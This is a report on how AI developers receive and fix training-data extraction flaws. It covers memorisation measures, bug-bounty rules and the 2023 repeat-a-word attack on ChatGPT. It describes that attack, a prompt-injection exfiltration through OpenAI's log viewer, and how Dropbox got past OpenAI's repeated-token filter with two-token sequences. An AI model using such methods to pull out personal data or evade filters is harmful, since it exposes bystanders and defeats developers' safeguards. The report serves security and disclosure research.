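# How AI developers handle reported extraction flaws, and whether their fixes remove the leak

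## What is an extraction vulnerability, and what would count as fixing it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web, and memorises some of them in the process. An extraction vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone recover this memorised text by sending the model prompts. The term also covers flaws that reveal other information the developer meant to keep private, such as hidden instructions. Researchers have found such flaws in products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They often tell the developer privately and wait about three months before publishing. The developer may change something in the meantime, but outsiders can rarely tell whether the change removed the memorised text or only blocked one way of extracting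 it.

A leak can harm people who have never used the model. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, count among the victims both users whose conversations went into training and bystanders whose details were on the web. They also warn that memorisation is only one of five kinds of privacy incident involving language models and gets a disproportionate share of research. Authors and publishers lose control of their work when a model recites it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, point out that developers could lose their models too, because courts have ordered the destruction of bootleg DVDs and could order the same for a model that counts as an infringing copy. Besides attacks that extract training data, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large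 Language Models*, describe attacks that copy a model's abilities, recover parts of its internals or steal the prompts that steer it.

### Tokens, weights and memorised text

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's rule of thumb for English is that a token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no documents in readable form, so nobody can look one up there.

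Some passages nevertheless survive training almost intact. The way to see this is to work out how likely the model is to produce a given continuation word for word. If the opening of a passage is the prefix and the next 50 tokens, s₁ to s₅₀, are the suffix, then

P(suffix | prefix) = P(s₁ | prefix) × P(s₂ | prefix, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | prefix, s₁ … s₄₉)

The probability of generating a 50-token suffix is the product of 50 token probabilities, so it is normally tiny. Even if the model gave the right token a 90 per cent probability every time, it would produce the whole suffix in only about one attempt in 200. Yet when Cooper and colleagues tested a passage from *The Great Gatsby* on Meta's Llama 1 30B, the probability was 35 per cent, so fewer than three attempts should be enough on average. For a later Llama model and a novel published after its training, no suffix reached even 10⁻¹³ per cent,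 apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, and luck does not explain a gap of that size.

Memorisation means that a model's weights hold enough information to reproduce specific training text. Extraction means getting the model to output that text, or other withheld information, by querying it. Extracting a training text shows that the model has memorised it, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a different prompt might have worked.

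In the standard test, a tester gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from the training data and checks whether it returns the other 50 exactly. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most common procedure both in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models. Some studies also count near-verbatim matches, which follow the source over long passages but allow small differences.

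Tests that use fewer than 50 tokens are more likely to mistake predictable text for memorised text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared Wikipedia passages from the public training data of the language model OLMo 2 32B with passages from entries dated after its training. When the model had to produce ten tokens, it completed 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The later passages, which it could not have memorised, implied a false-positive rate of 1.84 per cent, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could have been text the model predicted without memorising it. At 50 tokens, the two figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent.

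Low averages like these can hide large differences between books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of the passages that Cooper and colleagues sampled at random from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books, but it had memorised almost all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter novel.

### With the opening and without it

In the standard test, the tester already has the passage, a large advantage that an attacker hunting for private data usually lacks. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the two situations. It calls text discoverably memorised if the model completes it when given the true opening, and extractably memorised if an adversary with no access to the training data can construct a prompt that produces it.

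They then measured the overlap between the two methods on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model whose training data are public. For the blind attack, they prompted the model with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated several hundred billion tokens and searched the training set for matches. Prompting with the true opening extracted 5,010 passages in their comparison. The blind attack recovered 1,799 of these, a little over a third, and another 618 that the first method had missed. A developer who runs only the standard test, prompting with the true opening, will therefore overlook some text that a stranger could obtain.

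How much the distinction matters depends on the data. Anyone can type the first sentence of a famous novel, but an attacker looking for a stranger's phone number needs a prompt that works without prior knowledge of the training text.

Even when a tester has the passage, one failed attempt to extract it is weak evidence that the model can't reproduce it, because the result can depend on the prompt. In the experiments on books, openings of up to 800 tokens extracted text that shorter ones had not, although some passages never appeared with openings of any length tested. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tests whether individual passages stay exposed, disappear or newly appear when other text surrounds the prompt.

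### Production models and open-weight models

A production model is one that a company offers to the public as a product, with its safeguards in place. Outsiders send prompts and receive text. Ahmed and colleagues, who worked on four such models, could not see the probabilities behind the answers and had only limited control over how each model chose its tokens. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, so a tester can calculate the probability of any passage directly, without waiting for the model to generate it.

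The difference also determines what a developer can do after a report. A company that hosts its own model can add a filter for every user the same day. It can't do this for downloaded copies, because whoever runs one chooses which filters to use, if any, and can keep the old version after the developer releases a new one.

### The prompt and the flaw behind it

Computer security has long distinguished a vulnerability from an exploit. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates reports of software flaws. Its *CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that allows someone to violate a security policy, whether or not the policy is written down. An exploit is one particular way of using a vulnerability.

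The researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023 used a database example to explain the difference between blocking an exploit and fixing the vulnerability behind it. Suppose a website builds its database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. Instead of a name, a visitor could enter a command that deletes the table of users. The site's owner could install a firewall that rejects any input containing the words "drop table". That would stop this exploit, but the program would still paste untrusted text into its commands, and other inputs would do similar damage.

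In their own attack, the exploit was a request to repeat one word forever. They described the vulnerability as having two parts. The model had memorised much of its training data, and it could be made to diverge, meaning that it stopped behaving like a chatbot and instead produced text like its training data. A filter for repeated words fixes neither the memorisation nor the model's ability to diverge.

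The analogy helps distinguish a patch from a repair, but it is less useful for showing what a repair would look like. Developers can prevent database injection by writing queries so that the database never treats input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argued that language models have no equivalent fix, because they don't separate instructions from data internally and only predict the next token. He was discussing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes, but his argument seems to apply to divergence too, since the developer is again relying on trained habits instead of the firm boundary a database has.

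Coordinated disclosure means telling a developer about a flaw privately and agreeing when to publish it. The disclosure window is the time between the private report and the planned publication. Many researchers still call this practice "responsible disclosure". CERT/CC avoids that phrase because it implies a judgement that vendors and finders dispute. Vendors consider it irresponsible to publish before a patch exists, while finders object to slow patching on the same grounds.

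### Where a developer can intervene

A mitigation is any change that makes an exploit harder, whether or not it removes the vulnerability. Developers can apply mitigations anywhere from the user's prompt to the model itself.

An input filter checks each prompt and blocks those it flags before the model answers. It is quick to add and catches the attacks its designers anticipated. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword a request without limit.

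An output filter checks the answer and blocks or alters certain text before the user sees it. It works whatever the prompt was, but it has to recognise what it is looking for. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman, which must itself contain information about what he looks like. Removing material from the model may therefore leave it elsewhere in the product.

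Alignment training comes after the first phase of training and teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Although it changes the weights, its aim is to change how the model responds, and a model can learn to decline a request for a passage that is still stored in the weights.

The developer also controls the programming interface (API) through which other software queries the model, so it can limit the number of queries, withhold the token probabilities or remove settings that an attack depends on. Nasr and colleagues mention that OpenAI already prevented users from inserting the special marker that separates documents during training. The marker might have made a model ignore its prompt and start a new document.

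A fix can also target the model's weights. The surest approach is to delete the text from the training data and train a new model from scratch, but Bogen and colleagues say this is often prohibitively expensive at today's scale. Unlearning, a cheaper alternative, changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. Despite the name, many unlearning methods don't attempt to remove the information. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes methods intended to remove information from those intended only to suppress it, and notes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

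Finally, the developer can withdraw the model. Ahmed and colleagues noticed in November 2025, during their disclosure window, that Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude's own interface. They did not suggest that their report was the reason, and companies routinely retire old models. Withdrawal ends access through the product, but the successor may have memorised the same books.

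### Three meanings of "fixed"

When a developer or a researcher calls an extraction flaw fixed, the word can stand for any of these claims:

1. The known prompt no longer works.
2. No practical prompt works.
3. The data are no longer in the weights.

Anyone with access to the model can check whether the known prompt still works by sending it again, preferably many times because the output varies. A refusal shows that this prompt no longer works, but not whether a different word, a longer opening or a request in another form would work.

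The claim that no practical prompt works covers prompts nobody has tried. It also needs a number, because "practical" depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Cooper and colleagues show how much that number matters in their 2026 analysis of *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B. They counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than anything in a newer book by the same author, published after training, excluding quotations from older sources. On that measure the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of the novel, but only 12.3 per cent would come out verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A passage at the threshold for memorisation has a probability of about 10⁻²¹ per attempt, so an attacker sending a thousand queries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95 per cent sure of seeing it once.

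Such a passage is in the weights but can't practically be extracted for now. That could change, because the estimate assumes one way of prompting the model and choosing its tokens. The same paper cites a search method that recovers some low-probability passages with about as much compute as drawing 20 samples. A developer's correct claim that no practical prompt works can therefore become false a year later, even if the model hasn't changed.

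Showing that the data are no longer in the weights is harder still, because failing to extract a passage is no evidence that it has gone. Retraining without the passage and its near-copies does settle the question, but it does not guarantee that the same words will never appear. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a deleted phone number, which a model may still generate because it has learned how phone numbers look. The model would then have produced the number by chance, which matters for deciding whether it holds someone's data but perhaps less to the person whose number it is.

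The last two claims differ less for open-weight models. Anyone who has the weights can remove the filters, choose the decoding method and train the model further, so "no practical prompt works" has to hold against people who can change the model as well as prompt it.

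## How is an extraction flaw reported, and which reports do developers accept?

Before a developer can fix an extraction flaw, someone has to report it, and whoever reads the report has to recognise it as a flaw. Large AI companies have reporting programmes similar to those for ordinary software, where a typical finding is a way into someone else's account or a company's server. Getting a model to recite its training data does not involve breaking into anything, so several companies treat it as a content issue, separate from security.

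### From evidence to publication

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) requires a report to give the type and severity of the flaw, its location, steps to reproduce it and proof such as scripts or screen recordings. Each report should cover one flaw and include any plans to publish. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers flaws in its Copilot assistant, also requires the conversation's ID. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the exact version of the model and how the person reporting the flaw accessed it, since a model like Claude also runs inside other companies' products. Most reporting forms collect only the model's name.

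Read literally, the rules for gathering evidence would forbid much of the work needed to show that a model has memorised a text. Anthropic forbids researchers from keeping any data they obtain or generating heavy traffic. OpenAI's bounty terms, as they stood in July 2024, required anyone who came across other people's data to stop testing, report it at once and delete all copies. Such rules are sensible for someone who has found a way into a database, but a researcher testing for memorisation usually has to send many prompts, keep the output and compare it with the source.

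Next the researcher chooses where to send the report. OpenAI takes security reports through Bugcrowd and Anthropic through HackerOne, and both firms run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In May 2026 Anthropic closed an older, separate disclosure programme, and it now directs everyone to its bounty (Anthropic, 2026). Microsoft has its own portal, Google has a reward programme for its AI products, and OpenAI also accepts encrypted reports outside its bounty. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues spoke to did not know the OpenAI and Anthropic channels existed.

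Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. OpenAI (2025) aims for the same in its policy on CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers, which identify entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The acknowledgement confirms only that the report has arrived. Reviewers then triage the report, deciding whether the flaw is real and how urgent it is. The first reviewers may work for the bounty company, so the developer's own staff may not see every report. If Anthropic confirms a flaw, it promises to tell the finder and to address the flaw "to the extent feasible". If OpenAI confirms one, it may reserve a CVE number and publish it later.

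The last step is to agree on publication. OpenAI's 2024 terms required researchers to keep the details confidential until its security team approved their release, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of the report. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 require written confirmation before a researcher tells anyone else about the flaw, although the company says it fully supports the right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. Neither company's own terms set a date after which a researcher may publish without permission, though Anthropic also refers researchers to HackerOne's general guidelines. Anthropic's separate *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is stricter. Its participants sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not discuss even resolved flaws without Anthropic's consent.

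### What a promise not to sue covers

Testing someone else's system can break its terms of service or the law, so reporting programmes usually include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Anthropic makes this promise but reserves the sole right to decide who acted in good faith. Microsoft's bounties also include a safe harbour. OpenAI's 2024 terms explicitly extended the protection to research on model behaviour, even though its bounty did not pay for such research. A safe harbour limited to conventional security flaws might not protect people who test what a model has memorised.

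A developer's promise not to sue does not bind third parties, such as a publisher whose novel appears in the results or a person whose details do. HackerOne's Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, introduced in January 2026, partly addresses this problem. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls.

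### Does a memorisation leak count?

Microsoft most clearly accepts reports of extraction flaws. Its classification of AI vulnerabilities includes "training data reconstruction" and sets the severity by how confidential the data are: important for confidential records, moderate for general ones and low for public ones. To qualify, the attacker must obtain a sufficiently accurate copy that would have been out of reach without the model. In the Copilot programme, a complete report of an important flaw in this class earns $4,000 and a moderate one $1,000. Reproducing public text is at most a low-severity flaw, which earns nothing.

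Microsoft excludes flaws in OpenAI's models from its programme and asks researchers to report them directly to OpenAI. The exclusion could cover many of these reports. If Copilot recites a memorised passage while running on an OpenAI model, the report probably belongs with OpenAI and falls under its rules.

Google (2023) also judged reports by whether the extracted text was confidential. Its criteria for AI reports accepted the extraction of training data only if the text was sensitive and not public. Copyright complaints went to a separate channel, so the programme did not count a model's reciting a novel as a security flaw. Google accepted the extraction of a product's hidden instructions only if they contained sensitive information, whereas Microsoft does not consider extracting hidden instructions a vulnerability.

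Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still listed training-data extraction in March 2025. That October, Google launched a dedicated programme for AI flaws, with rewards of up to $30,000. SecurityWeek reported that the programme excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules), prompt injections and alignment issues. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* lists "sensitive data exfiltration" among the qualifying flaws. That could cover a leak of private training data, although the phrase more often describes the theft of a user's own files or messages.

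Accepting only reports of leaked confidential data makes sense to a security team, since an attacker gains little from text that anyone can look up. But this rule poorly serves some of the people harmed by leaks. A reviewer could class a bystander's details as public because they were on the web. Authors have a similar problem, because published books are public.

At Anthropic, a memorisation leak seems to fall outside the security programme. The 2025 policy excludes adversarial testing of models and "content issues with model prompts and responses". The 2026 bounty rules also exclude model content, with jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations as examples. Neither text mentions memorised data. A researcher can write to an email address for model safety, but the paid safety programme doesn't cover such leaks. It offers up to $35,000, and only for universal jailbreaks (techniques that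 defeat the safeguards across a wide range of prompts) that yield detailed answers to harmful biological questions.

OpenAI's rules are the hardest to apply. Its CVE policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality of its systems or data, but excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", which include a model's behaviour and content. A memorisation leak fits both descriptions. If ChatGPT gives out a private phone number from its training data, it exposes confidential data, but the leak is also content the model wrote. Even a researcher who persuaded OpenAI that the leak was a technical flaw would probably not get a CVE number, because OpenAI generally assigns none to flaws on its own servers, where ChatGPT runs. The public CVE catalogue will therefore rarely include such a flaw or its fix.

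OpenAI's 2024 bounty terms excluded issues with the content of prompts and responses unless they had a "directly verifiable security impact" on an in-scope service. OpenAI reasoned that model safety issues are not discrete bugs that it can fix directly, which is a fair description of memorisation. The one suitable route in the terms was for academic research on the disclosure of training data, which OpenAI might reward in "very limited cases". Researchers were to send this work as papers to a disclosure address.

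In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as security flaws. It covers hijacked agents, exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around its account controls, but does not list training-data extraction. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A leak of someone's home address might well meet the first condition, but would probably not meet the second unless OpenAI accepted a filter for that address as the remedy.

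For attacks that hijack an agent, OpenAI also requires the behaviour to occur at least half the time. It does not apply this threshold to extraction. The threshold would suit extraction poorly, because it would exclude the *Great Gatsby* passage that Llama 1 30B was likely to reproduce within three attempts.

OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* lists protection against "unintended exposure of private training data" among the research priorities for its security grants, but a researcher with a specific leak to report still has to work out which of several addresses will accept it. The comparison by Longpre and colleagues includes systems run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but none run by Meta or xAI.

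### Telling a leak from an invention

Suppose a chatbot produces what looks like a stranger's medical record. The model may have memorised it, the software may have mixed up two users' sessions, or the model may have made it up. The output can look the same in all three cases. The user can search the web for a match, but only the developer can search the server logs and, for most production models, the training data.

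In May 2025 a researcher reported to OpenAI what looked like other people's chats. The researcher had sent recordings close to the 1,500-second limit to a transcription service and received fluent answers, in several languages, to questions the researcher had not asked. One was a financial report on a little-known company in Kazakhstan. The company was real, and when told not to search the web, ChatGPT said it had no such figures. The researcher concluded that the report came from another user's session.

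The researcher received an automated acknowledgement, then heard nothing for almost seven weeks. On 15 July the researcher published a warning without technical details, and OpenAI's security team replied the next day. A bug discarded the entire input when a recording produced too many tokens, so the model started from an empty prompt and generated text from a more or less random first token. When the researcher looked again at the Kazakh company's figures, most were round numbers, and those the researcher checked did not match public sources. The researcher corrected the post and apologised.

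OpenAI's explanation ruled out other users' sessions as the source. An empty prompt can also make a model output memorised text, but the wrong figures suggest that the model invented this text. The reporting rules also contributed to the delay. The researcher avoided Bugcrowd because its terms seemed to forbid publication even after a fix, and wrote to a mailbox that no person answered.

A reviewer can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real flaw as an invention. Uzonyi (2026), in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, describes receiving what appeared to be another person's medical information during ordinary use. A reviewer closed his first report as "not reproducible" and requested proof of impact, and a follow-up was marked as a duplicate. After a further report, OpenAI reopened the case because an internal review had found a technical flaw that "occurred only in narrow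 conditions". OpenAI fixed the flaw, gave it the top priority rating and paid $2,000. Bugcrowd published the case in August 2026.

Uzonyi contradicts himself on whether the medical information was real. He writes in his abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data was another user's, but he later writes that OpenAI did not confirm this or that the output contained personal or health information. OpenAI did acknowledge output that "appeared to contain potentially sensitive information", so the safest reading is that it found and fixed a real flaw without publicly establishing where the text came from.

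Uzonyi recommends that nobody close a report of leaked personal data as irreproducible until someone with access to the logs has compared it with real records. For a memorisation leak, the equivalent would be a search of the training data, which would help because the same prompt can fail many times before it works again. Uzonyi also argues that specific, consistent details should prompt such a check. They do justify one, but the invented accounts of the Kazakh company show that such details prove little.

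Developers may not accept a report even when its evidence is clear and reproducible. *OpenAI API Logs*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a leak in OpenAI's log viewer, the page where developers who build on OpenAI's models review past conversations. PromptArmor planted instructions in a source that an app's model would read, and the model responded by writing an image link with the user's private data in the web address. The app blocked that reply. But when the app's developer opened the conversation in the log viewer, the viewer tried to load the image and so sent the data to the attacker's server.

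PromptArmor reported this on 17 November 2025, supplied step-by-step instructions three days later and then answered three rounds of questions. On 4 December the triagers closed the report as "not applicable". OpenAI had never seen the original report, and it confirmed the flaw only after PromptArmor published its findings. It reopened the case on 22 January 2026. PromptArmor's explanation is that prompt injections are hard to fit into existing vulnerability categories. The scope rules show that memorisation leaks are also hard to categorise.

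These cases became known because someone went public, so they can't show how often triage goes wrong. Even at Google, which has long experience of bounties, most reports do not lead to a fix. According to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, Google received over 140 reports on its generative AI products in the first year, and about one in six led to a mitigation, a rate similar to that of its other programmes.

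AI tools have since made it easy to produce plausible reports of bugs that don't exist. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, reports that Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source programme that October, after a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. Anthropic's bounty rules let it close unvalidated reports from scanners or AI. A reviewer with a long queue of invalid reports has good reason to dismiss any that can't be reproduced quickly, and these will sometimes include a real extraction flaw.

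### When one flaw affects several developers

Developers train on much of the same web text and many of the same books, so an attack that works on one model may work on others, and the finder has to tell each company. In its policy, Anthropic asks finders to report separately to every affected developer and promises never to restrict those reports. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who asked them where to report a flaw in several companies' models. These researchers usually had to report it in several places, on forms that ranged from 7 fields at OpenAI's Bugcrowd programme to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

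Publication also becomes harder to arrange. If one company finishes early and allows the researcher to publish, readers learn how to attack the others. If every company has to agree, publication waits for the slowest. Developers could reduce the problem by warning each other. In its undated statement *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, Anthropic argued for a process for developers to share significant risks and the measures against them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors, even when the same flaw could plausibly affect them too.

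In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring and Householder (2021) of CERT/CC carried out a thought experiment about what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers, the shared identifiers for software vulnerabilities. They followed the consequences from discovery through to response, for both algorithms and individual trained models. Academic researchers already knew about many flaws in the algorithms but had no clear way to reach the people who ran the affected systems. Spring and Householder thought CVE numbers might help connect the two groups.

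Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) that AI needs a different process, modelled on coordinated disclosure but open to more than security vulnerabilities. They define a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. Under that definition, a researcher would only have to show that the developer had not designed the model to recite a passage, not that the passage was confidential. The definition depends on developers stating what their models are for, and a vague statement would allow the same disputes.

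The most developed attempt is FLARE-AI, a single online form that Longpre and colleagues built after their survey. It accepts any kind of flaw, following earlier work from 2025. It has six required questions, and up to 30 fields for those who want to give more detail. The finished report is machine-readable, and the researcher can download it or send it to several developers, coordinators and databases at once. By default the system keeps no copy, so the researcher controls who sees the report.

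Longpre and colleagues' partners on the FLARE-AI reporting form include CERT/CC, the non-profit MITRE, the model-hosting site Hugging Face, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several have committed to connect their systems to the form. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster triage. Developers also still decide how to handle the reports they receive. OpenAI could receive a well-structured report of a memorisation leak through FLARE-AI and still class it as model content.

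Keeping a flaw secret before publication normally gives a company time to protect its users. This works less well for open-weight models, because the developer can't recall them. Firms that host the model can use the time to add filters, and the developer can prepare a new version, but neither step protects someone who runs an old copy privately. A researcher might therefore publish how much a model has memorised but leave out the prompts that produce private details, since those prompts will keep working on old copies.

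More people also need to be informed, including hosting companies and anyone who has trained the model further, since their versions may have inherited the memorised text. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work any flaws that spread through further training or shared training data. A public number would be more useful for a downloadable model than for a hosted product, because users need a way to find out whether their copy is affected. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to vulnerabilities in software that it distributes, including those that users have to fix themselves, but its policy does not specify whether downloadable weights count as software.

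## What happened after ChatGPT was shown to leak its training data?

On 11 July 2023, Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT sometimes behaved strangely if a prompt repeated a word. His team did not understand why until 31 July. They then compared the output with the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and found long passages that appeared in both. They sent OpenAI a draft paper on 30 August, waited 90 days and published on 28 November.

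Other people had already seen the same behaviour without recognising it as a leak. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how their team at Dropbox, the file-storage company, found in April 2023 that repeated characters could make OpenAI's models ignore their instructions and produce what looked like invented text. Dropbox, which builds features on those models, published the finding that summer. Nasr and colleagues report that several independent researchers also discovered the exploit in early August, and that at least one posted about it online. The trick was therefore public before OpenAI received the report, and the 90 days of confidentiality kept secret only that some of the strange output was training data.

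### How the attack worked

Nasr and colleagues began with the random Wikipedia snippets that had worked on open models. These work poorly on chatbots because the software places each message inside a conversation, so the model replies to the snippet instead of continuing it. Alignment training also makes extraction harder. When the team asked ChatGPT to continue a sentence about the number of staff at the BBC, it apologised that the user had not provided complete information, although it had memorised the passage.

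The team collected 50 million tokens this way from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. Only 0.02 per cent of them were in passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the web. The figure was at least 0.85 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation. On this evidence, ChatGPT looked safer than any other model in the study.

In the new attack, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever. It usually repeated the word a few hundred times, then produced other text. Much of this text was nonsense, but some was an exact copy of training data. Memorised text made up roughly 3 per cent of the model's tokens, about 150 times the rate under ordinary testing. The researchers suspected that long repetition affects the model in much the same way as the marker that separates documents during training.

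Asking ChatGPT to repeat "company" drew out memorised text over 100 times as often as asking it to repeat "know". All the words that worked were single tokens. When Nasr and colleagues asked for a word made up of several tokens, ChatGPT either kept repeating it correctly or replied that doing so would not be productive. They concluded that such words never cause the model to diverge, but Dropbox's engineers soon had reason to doubt this.

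### How the researchers knew it was training data

OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so the team compared the output with a substitute. They merged four public collections of training text, most of it from the web, into one of about 9 terabytes. They then built a suffix array, an index that lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. A program can use this index to look up a passage like a word in a dictionary, without reading the whole collection. The index took up 45 terabytes, and building it and running all the study's searches took three weeks on one large machine.

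The team counted a match only if it was at least 50 tokens long. To choose that length, they measured the chance overlap between the collections and news articles written later. Apart from direct quotations, no overlap exceeded 25 tokens, and they doubled this figure to be safe.

The method misses any training text that the four collections lack. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 pieces of output, they found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in their own collection. More importantly, both searches can confirm only text that is already public. The study therefore shows that ChatGPT leaked a great deal of public text, but not how much private text it might also have leaked. Much of what the team found would have earned nothing under the reward rules that Google and Microsoft later wrote for their own products.

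The team extracted over 10,000 different passages with about $200 in queries. In a later version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) put the number at 27,171 for the same budget. The longest passage had more than 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others included complete poems, paragraphs from novels, computer code, text from dating sites and a Bitcoin address.

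About 93 per cent of the passages appeared only once, which suggests that the team had extracted only a small part of what was available. They estimated that a better-funded attacker could recover about a gigabyte. This is an informed guess, because it assumes that ChatGPT would keep producing new passages as GPT-Neo 6B had over a much longer run. A standard statistical estimate from the ChatGPT data alone gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences, which the team thought was far too low.

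The finding that drew most attention was that 16.9 per cent of the 15,000 outputs the researchers examined contained memorised personal information. The researchers flagged anything that looked like personal details and checked whether it appeared in their collection. One output contained a company founder's email signature, including a mobile number.

This percentage describes output from the attack, so ordinary users would have seen such details far less often. The category included web addresses and social media handles as well as phone numbers and birthdays, and some of the details belonged to businesses. Engadget's *A 'silly' attack made ChatGPT reveal real phone numbers and email addresses* mentions the contact details of an American law firm. The 2025 version used an automated search for only phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 9.5 per cent of 15,309 outputs. Even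 so, anyone with $200 could have obtained the contact details of real people who may never have used ChatGPT.

### Why ordinary tests had missed it

The team could now run the standard memorisation test on ChatGPT, because the attack had revealed part of its training data. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted, gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each and asked it to finish them. Although the model had produced all of these passages under the attack, it completed 3.5 per cent of them exactly and another 4 per cent almost exactly.

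GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75 per cent of the same passages. A developer who tested only the finished chatbot would have seen a low completion rate and might reasonably have concluded that alignment training had solved the problem. Testing the model before that training would probably have exposed the memorisation, but outsiders couldn't because OpenAI had not released that version.

### When did the first filter arrive?

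OpenAI did not respond to Engadget's request for comment. Most of the evidence about its fix comes from outsiders who sent prompts, and their results conflict.

Engadget and Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT just revealed a bunch of personal user data* both date the patch to 30 August, which was the day OpenAI received the draft. Dropbox's records show that the filter was not yet running on the API almost two months later. On 26 October, Dropbox's engineers sent GPT-3.5 one prompt that repeated a single token 3,500 times and another that repeated one 16,000 times, and the model answered both.

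Breitenbach and Wood are inconsistent about when OpenAI began filtering repeated single tokens in its API. In one passage they write that it had done so "by the time of" the paper published on 28 November, and in another that it did so after publication. The earliest refusal they show is from 4 January 2024, so the filter must have started between 26 October and 4 January. In their paper, Nasr and colleagues thank OpenAI for working with them to mitigate the flaw, which suggests that OpenAI had done something before publication, though it may not have been this filter.

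Journalists who tried the attack on ChatGPT's website just after publication also got different results. Engadget asked ChatGPT to repeat the word "reply" and received someone's name and Skype ID, and Tom's Guide received a man's name and phone number. But 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* says ChatGPT refused to repeat "poem", and SecurityWeek's *Simple Attack Allowed Extraction of ChatGPT Training Data* reported that the attack no longer worked.

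OpenAI may have been introducing the block in stages, or the block may have covered some words before others. Neither Engadget nor Tom's Guide mentions checking the details ChatGPT produced against a source, so the model could have invented them. Their tests are good evidence that ChatGPT still diverged that week, but weaker evidence that it still leaked training data.

By 4 December ChatGPT was flagging requests to repeat a word forever as a possible breach of its rules, according to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*. Mezha.Media reported that in that test the model wrote "computer" several dozen times before the warning appeared. An input filter would have stopped the request before the first word, so the website seems to have also checked the answer. A month later, Dropbox encountered a different filter on the API, which refused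 any prompt that repeated a single token too many times.

### How Dropbox got past it

Nasr and colleagues had reported that their attack worked only when it repeated a single token, and OpenAI's API filter blocked such repetition. During a routine security review, Dropbox's engineers tried repeating sequences of two tokens instead.

On 8 January 2024 they sent GPT-3.5 a prompt that repeated one such sequence 2,048 times. They had come across the sequence by chance. The model replied with text from the public documentation of a programming tool. Four sentences closely matched the original, with 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens in common. None met the 50-token standard that Nasr and colleagues had used, but two were well above the 25 tokens that Nasr's team had found could match by chance. The four matches together are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

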